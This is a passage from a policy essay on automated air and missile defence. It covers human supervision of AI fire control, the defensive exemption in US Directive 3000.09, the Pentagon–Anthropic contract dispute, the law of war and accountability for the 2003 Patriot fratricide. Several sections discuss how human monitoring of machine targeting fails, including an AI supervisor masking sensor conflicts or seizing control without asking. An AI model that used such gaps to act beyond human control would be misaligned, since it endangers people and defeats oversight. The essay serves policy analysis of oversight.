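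Planted errors would be useful even if they taught crews nothing, because trainers could use them to measure how many errors crews catch. About 100 of them would give a catch rate accurate to within roughly ten percentage points. That rate would probably be higher than the rate for real errors, since people who see a planted error every hour stay more alert than people who see a real one every few years. Trainers should also count the real threats that crews wrongly reject, because a crew that refused to fire at anything would otherwise get a perfect score.

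### Displays that show doubt

McGuirl and Sarter tested a display of this kind with 30 instructor pilots. In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids by Presenting Dynamic System Confidence Information* (2006), a computer advised them how to handle ice on a simulated aircraft. Pilots who could see the computer's changing confidence stalled less often than pilots who knew only its overall reliability, and were more likely to reverse a response that wasn't working.

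A similar display would help an air defence crew when the classifier can't decide between a missile and a jet, but when the classifier is confidently wrong, the display might make the crew less likely to look further. The display should therefore also show the evidence behind the label and the condition of the sensors. In the Tornado case, it could have shown that the battery lacked some IFF codes and that the missile criteria were broad.

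Cowen and Williams suggest making operators work through alternatives before they accept a recommendation, but they don't report a test of this. Working through alternatives might keep them engaged during a slow drone raid, but it would use up the whole veto window against a fast missile.

### Handing over tasks gradually

Patriot crews could either do much of the work themselves or, in automatic mode, do almost none. A more gradual design would automate tracking and weapon choice first, keep identification with a person for as long as time allows, and announce each further step before taking it. Cowen and Williams recommend something similar for automation that is struggling to compensate for a problem. In their example, an unmanned boat increases engine power to make up for a fouled propeller. The automation should alert the operator to the growing strain while it is still coping, before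 the engine fails.

The Rafale study gives this idea some support, because participants did well when the AI asked before taking over. It doesn't test the more dangerous case, in which the machine suddenly hands control back to a person who hasn't been following events. Paul and colleagues say their system could eventually take control without asking when time is short. A defence system that did this would move the human from in the loop to on the loop when they had the least time to notice.

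### Fewer targets for each supervisor

A supervisor with fewer tracks has longer to check each one. In the simulator experiment, people caught failures well when they had nothing else to do, which supports giving supervisors fewer tasks. But a light workload isn't enough, since the crew that shot down the Tornado had a minute to check one threatening track and still fired. Boredom may also return if the load is too light, so the best number of targets per supervisor is probably between the smallest an army can afford and the largest a person can manage.

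### Tests with an AI supervisor

None of the experiments described here included an AI supervisor. The Rafale study came closest. Its AI recommended changes in who controlled what, but managed only part of one aircraft's flight. Results from simpler aids may not apply to an AI supervisor, because it can hide disagreements between sensors that would have made a person suspicious.

An army could test whether human supervisors catch the machine's errors by running the same simulated raids with and without the AI supervisor, planting errors in individual sensors as well as in the final assignments, and giving some crews a display of the conflicting evidence. Such a test is urgent because the Army plans engagement centres with minimal staff, where one person may soon do the checking that a whole crew does now. Armed Forces Journal's *Not by Widgets Alone* suggested years ago that many future systems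 would put soldiers in a position like that of Patriot crews.

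## Who sets the rules and who answers for mistakes

In the United States, Directive 3000.09 normally requires three top officials to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before it enters service. Paragraph 1.2.d lists the exceptions, so it largely determines whether anyone senior has to examine an automatic defence before soldiers use it. The main exception closely fits Phalanx.

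### The defensive exemption

The Department of Defense's 2023 directive exempts a weapon from senior review if it meets several conditions. An operator must supervise the weapon, and it must select only "materiel" targets (equipment, not people). It must be used for "local defense" of an installation with people in it, or of a ship, vehicle or aircraft with people aboard, against attacks that are time-critical or meant to saturate the defence.

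There is a good case for exempting the weapon from senior review. It fires at things that are already coming towards people, and navies had decades of experience with such guns before the directive existed. The department also still requires realistic testing, operator training and a legal review for exempt weapons. But hitting something that was not a target is the worst mistake an air defence can make, and only the instructions for the senior review require reviewers to verify that the design and the plan for using it account for "risks to non-targets".

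Restricting a weapon to "materiel" targets protects fewer people than it seems to, because a fighter jet is equipment even with two people in it. A weapon that automatically shoots at crewed aircraft can therefore meet the restriction.

The military service that wants the weapon decides whether the exemption applies. It has to document the decision, and a working group will advise if asked, but the directive doesn't require the service to publish its reasons.

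The exemption has grown since the Department of Defense first wrote it in 2012.

| Subject | 2012 text | 2023 text |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted targets | Anything except people | Materiel |
| Defending an installation | Staffed installations, with no mention of networks | Also covers a networked weapon located somewhere else |
| Defending a crewed ship, vehicle or aircraft | Weapons on board | Weapons on board or in a network |
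| Defending uncrewed vehicles and vessels | Not exempt | Exempt, if they are deployed on operations |
| Semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform that loses its link | Must not select new targets by itself | No matching sentence |
| Waiver of senior review in an urgent need | Cannot remove the legal review | The waiver paragraph has no such limit, though a separate duty to conduct legal reviews remains |

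When the new text came out, Garamone (2023) wrote in the department news article *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* that the core of the directive "remains unchanged". That fairly describes the general standard of human judgment, but not the exemption.

The clause on uncrewed vehicles is oddly permissive. It doesn't mention local defence, and the attack need not be time-critical or a saturation attack, so a weapon that protects an empty drone boat has fewer conditions to meet than one that protects sailors. The earlier arithmetic on certainty suggests that its conditions should be stricter. If the only thing at stake is a drone boat and the harm from losing it is 2 instead of 50, the certainty needed before risking a friendly jet rises from 67% to 98%. The department could fix this by applying the conditions for crewed ships to uncrewed ones.

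### Can a network of bases be "local"?

Suppose one AI supervisor controls the launchers at eight bases spread over 300 kilometres. A cruise missile is heading for the third base, and the supervisor fires an interceptor from the first. The directive does not define "local defense". The phrase is also missing from the flow chart meant to help officials decide whether a weapon needs review, so an official who relied on the chart would never have to consider whether this counts as local defense.

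The phrase could describe what each shot protects. The network then qualifies, because the interceptor defends a particular base and the 2023 text expressly allows the weapon to be elsewhere. It could instead describe the reach of the whole system, in which case eight bases are too many. The reference to networked defence supports the first reading, although "local" then adds little meaning.

A defence can protect a particular base only if it can roughly estimate where the missile is going. An interceptor in orbit that fires 15 seconds after a launch can't make that estimate, so it defends a country rather than a particular installation. The space-based part of Golden Dome would therefore probably need senior review, while the eight-base network probably would not.

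The network may fail a different condition for counting as operator-supervised, which is that a person can step in soon enough. In the worked example of the 30 missiles, a supervisor could check four tracks in the time available. If all eight bases were attacked at once, that would be one check for every two bases, and one person probably could not step in soon enough at all of them.

The rules also let an exempt network grow without senior review. If officials have already reviewed a weapon, they must review it again after a substantial change to its algorithms, targets or surroundings, but a modified version of an exempt weapon needs review only when its intended use falls outside the exemption. Engineers could add a ninth base and then a twentieth, retesting the software each time, without any of the three officials seeing the result. A simple remedy would be to require a senior review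 when one supervisor starts to control weapons at more than one site. This would be narrower than CSIS's proposal to treat the coordinating software as a weapon in its own right.

### The revision ordered in June 2026

President Trump ordered a new version of the directive on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Secretary of War 90 days, until 3 September, to issue it and requires a review every year after that. The department does not appear to have published a revised directive by early December, and it isn't clear whether it is late or has issued one privately. Until a new version appears, the 2023 text is the best public guide to the exemption.

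The memorandum gives some idea of what a revision must contain. AI systems must be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. "Controllability" means being able to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed", a requirement that a supervisor could meet by stopping a battery after it had shot down the wrong aircraft. One of the memorandum's four headings is accountability. That section makes commanders answerable for duties concerning censorship, ideological bias, surveillance and civil liberties, but does not mention firing at the wrong target. The memorandum also calls for a classified annex, which may contain some of the rules for air defence.

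NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a Pentagon official as saying that, under the directive, "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". This is wrong, because the directive allows weapons that can fire without anyone's approval. Colonel Pelini made the same mistake in 2021.

Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 version at the Pentagon, told NOTUS that he was not very worried about the revision, because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons. He thought Congress could do more by putting human judgement about the use of force into law. Members have several proposals:

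- The House committee's defence bill for 2027 would extend the directive to mission planning, which an analyst called a "big change" in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*.
- The Senate's version would require the department to report incidents involving autonomous weapons, according to NOTUS. Senator Mark Kelly also added a provision on keeping human authority over lethal force, as O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, report.
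- A bill from the Office of Senator Coons (2026) would have personnel "consistently monitor" any AI-enabled autonomous weapon in use.

The incident reports would help air defence most, because nobody can currently count false engagements from public sources. A duty to monitor is less strict than it sounds, because a person watching a gun with half a second to veto its fire would meet it.

The Institute for Law & AI lists a policy on autonomous weapons waivers among the notable provisions of the defence act for 2026. ETO AGORA summarises legislation that requires the department to notify the defence committees of each waiver within 30 days, giving the reasons for it and its expected duration. But a weapon that fits the defensive exemption doesn't need a waiver, so Congress receives no such notice about it.

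In October 2026, a congressional watchdog found that weapons and other projects with AI do not always closely follow the Pentagon's AI guidelines, according to *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026). The projects the watchdog surveyed included target recognition. This matters more for exempt weapons, which rely on the ordinary guidelines without a senior review to catch lapses.

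### Anthropic, missile defence and drone swarms

A company that supplies AI can also try to set rules through its contract, as Anthropic did with its Claude models. The Pentagon wanted to use them for all lawful purposes. Anthropic was willing to adapt its terms but refused two uses, mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* quotes chief executive Dario Amodei's reason for refusing the second: such weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", but today's frontier systems are "simply not reliable enough" to power them.

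The Pentagon and Anthropic disagree about what they said on missile defence. The Washington Post reported in February 2026 that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, had asked whether the military could use Claude to help shoot down a nuclear missile heading for the United States. According to a defence official, Amodei replied that the Pentagon could call the company and they would work it out. Anthropic called this account false and said it had already agreed to let the military use Claude for missile defence.

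In interviews the following month, Michael said he had raised a series of scenarios with Anthropic, which offered one exception for a hypersonic missile and another for a swarm of drones. He rejected this case-by-case approach because he could not predict everything the military might need AI for over the next 20 years.

These accounts agree that Anthropic was prepared to allow some defensive uses, but they differ on whether it gave permission in advance or would have required a phone call. The difference matters because an exception already in the contract causes no delay, whereas nobody can call a supplier during a 90-second engagement, and the Pentagon would be right to refuse terms that required it.

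Michael's objection to exceptions as such is weaker, because the Pentagon regulates its own weapons in the same way. Officials wrote the list of exceptions in paragraph 1.2.d in 2012 without predicting everything, and extended it in 2023 when networks and drone boats became more important. His better point is that the department can rewrite its directive whenever it likes but needs Anthropic's consent to change a contract. A supplier that refuses consent could leave a gap in a defence, but it may also know better than its customer how often its model fails.

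The dispute was more about future uses than present ones. The Congressional Research Service notes that the department is not publicly known to use Claude or any other frontier model inside an autonomous weapon. Assigning launchers to missiles is mostly a job for faster and simpler software.

The Pentagon responded by labelling Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands* connects this to a clause in the June memorandum that bars companies from being able to disable, degrade or materially change an AI system the armed forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. The White House also tells agencies to end contracts, where the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against its policy, though agencies can grant exceptions for up to a year. The ban on remote shutdown is sensible for an air defence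 crew, since a supplier who switched off the software during a raid could get people killed. The ban doesn't stop a company from refusing to sell the software.

Anthropic went to court in March 2026, and later that month a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the government's measures. In April, an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a designation made under a separate law. Both rulings were interim, and later orders may have replaced them. Neither decided whether a company may refuse to let the military use its model in an autonomous weapon.

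### What the law of war requires

The law of war applies equally to defensive and offensive fire. Under the main treaty on the subject, the First Additional Protocol of 1977 to the Geneva Conventions, violence against an adversary is an attack "whether in offence or in defence". The United States has not joined the protocol but broadly accepts three of its principles as binding.

**Distinction** means that forces may attack only fighters and military objectives. An incoming missile is plainly a military objective, so the difficulty is in correctly identifying an object as a missile. A reasonable mistake does not break the rule, but a commander who set a battery to fire at anything in the sky near a working airport would probably break it.

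Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. With interceptors, much of that harm comes from falling debris. Over a crowded market, the harm may be excessive if the target is a cheap surveillance drone but not if it is a cruise missile. The weapon-target formula has no term for people on the ground, so a commander has to make this judgement beforehand, perhaps by marking areas where automatic fire at drones is forbidden.

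**Precautions** include doing everything feasible to verify the target, and cancelling an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian. What is feasible depends on the circumstances. A ship that has 332 seconds to decide about a slow drone can have a person check it, so a captain who leaves automatic mode on for convenience has arguably not done everything feasible. The same ship has no time to decide about the fast missile, so the firing limits have to provide the verification.

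Defenders also have a duty to keep nearby civilians away from the dangers of fighting as far as feasible. Iran failed to do this when it left its airspace open to airliners in January 2020.

The law is less clear about how much one judgement can cover. If every shot is a separate attack, somebody should verify every target where that is feasible, but if a whole night of automatic fire is one attack, the commander's decision at dusk may be enough. The second view is more convenient for fast defences, but it shares the weakness of any rule written before the attack. It is easier to justify if the authorisation expires quickly.

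These rules also leave a large gap for this subject, because they protect civilians and some others but don't protect a state's combat pilots from their own side's mistakes. The loss of an American jet to an American cruiser is a matter for American military law and Navy inquiries.

### Britain, NATO, China and the Red Cross

Britain's 2022 policy on military AI rejects weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". As in the American standard, the right amount of involvement depends on the situation. An officer on a Royal Navy ship with Phalanx could say that choosing automatic mode on the open sea is enough involvement.

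NATO's 2021 AI strategy sets out principles but does not list permitted weapons. Two of the principles apply to automatic fire: human responsibility must be clear, and people must be able to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. NATO lets each member decide how much time a supervisor needs to intervene.

China says it favours a ban on autonomous weapons, but it defines them very narrowly. In a 2018 paper for the UN talks, it gave them five characteristics: they are lethal, no human is involved at any stage of the task, nobody can stop them once they start, they kill indiscriminately, and they learn in ways people don't expect. A missile battery that can be switched off lacks at least one of these, so China could support a treaty on those terms and keep all its air defences.

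The International Committee of the Red Cross goes much further, calling since 2021 for binding rules that would prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and any that target people. Other autonomous weapons could be used only against objects that are military by nature and only where no civilians are present. The rules would also limit the duration, area and scale of their use and require supervision with time to intervene. A warship far from shipping lanes and air routes could meet most of these requirements, but the base near a civil airport could not, even with a protected corridor. A strict reading of the rule on civilians would also exclude a city's own missile defence.

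That last result is hard to accept, since a city needs defending because civilians live there. The Red Cross position would be more workable for air defence if the test were whether civilians might be in the line of fire and under falling debris, rather than whether any are nearby. Its limits on duration and scale need no such adjustment, because they are close to the expiry times and ammunition reserves that a careful commander would set anyway.

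### The UN talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. A group of government experts had to prepare elements of a possible agreement for the convention's review conference in November 2026. The UN's *New Agenda for Peace* had set 2026 as the target for a binding treaty. Just Security reported in July 2026 that the talks had made modest progress but had not met their core goals, partly because states still disagreed about what a lethal autonomous weapon is.

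Whatever the conference decided, it can't have changed the law that binds a crew in December 2026, because a new protocol to the convention takes effect six months after 20 states accept it and binds only states that have accepted it. The convention works by consensus, so one government can hold up an agreement. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes that a growing number of states want regulation or a ban.

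Under the drafts that the experts discussed up to 2025, states would not use weapons that can't comply with the law of war, and would keep the others under "context-appropriate human judgement and control", for example by limiting their targets, duration and area. The drafts had no separate exemption for defence. Their working description covered any weapon that identifies, selects and engages a target without human intervention in those tasks. That would include Phalanx in automatic mode, though the gun could satisfy the limits.

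Rules about what a weapon fires at, and for how long, seem better than a blanket exemption for defensive weapons because they are harder to evade. Governments describe many weapons as defensive, and a launcher that intercepts missiles today may fire at ground targets after a software update. However, these rules leave the crucial word "appropriate" undefined, as the American directive does.

### Who answered for Lieutenant White

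Critics of autonomous weapons often argue that nobody answers for a machine's mistakes. In the best-known version of this argument, the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that a programmer cannot foresee what a learning machine will do, a commander cannot control it, and a machine cannot be punished, so it would be unfair to hold any of them responsible.

The Patriot shot that killed Lieutenant Nathan White in 2003 is a good test of who answers for mistakes because, according to John Hawley, the tactical director meant only to get the launchers ready and nobody decided to fire.

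- **The operator.** US Central Command saw no grounds for disciplining the tactical director, despite the reprimand that an Army board had recommended.
- **The commanders.** Somebody chose to combine automatic mode with launchers on standby. The Defense Science Board criticised the reliance on automatic operation, but as a fault of the system and not of a named officer.
- **The state.** Under a Supreme Court decision of 1950, American service members and their families generally can't sue the government for deaths that arise from military service. No foreign government could claim compensation either, since both the weapon and the victim were American.
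- **The developer.** Since another Supreme Court case in 1988, a contractor has usually been safe from claims over a design if the government approved precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned of any dangers it knew about. Fighting in a war adds further protection. When relatives of people killed on Iran Air Flight 655 sued the United States and companies that had worked on Aegis, a federal appeals court dismissed the claims in 1992 because they arose from combat.

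So the critics are right about the outcome. A pilot died, and the public record doesn't show that anyone was punished or that his family had a clear way to win damages.

Sparrow's argument fits the Patriot case less well because it depends on a machine whose behaviour people could not foresee, and Patriot's identification problems were known before the war. People had written the criteria for classifying an object as a missile, trained crews to trust those criteria and chosen the system's operating mode, and any of them could have been asked to explain their decisions.

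A human decision to fire does not guarantee that an individual will be held responsible, either. The crew of the Vincennes fired deliberately, yet the Navy punished nobody, and Captain Rogers later received a medal. Iran took the case to the International Court of Justice, which led the United States to agree in 1996 to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims, without admitting liability. In the Gettysburg case, by contrast, investigators put most of the blame on the captain who decided to fire.

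Automatic fire makes blame harder to place. Investigators had one decision to examine on the Gettysburg but at least four in White's case, made by different people over months or years, most of them defensible on their own. Criminal law is poorly suited to this because a war crime generally requires intent or something close to it, and a commander's liability for subordinates' crimes doesn't easily extend to a machine, which can't commit a crime. Just Security finds similar uncertainty about a commander who approves an attack on a group of tanks that later scatters.

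States are easier to hold responsible than individuals, since international law attributes the acts of armed forces to the state whatever mode their weapons were in. States could pay civilian victims of automatic fire without waiting to find out who was at fault. For individuals, the most useful change would be to require one named officer to sign for each period of automatic fire, including its limits and expiry time, and to keep the record for any inquiry. The officer would not be to blame for every error within those limits, but would have to explain why the mode was on. Nobody gave that explanation in the public account of White's death.
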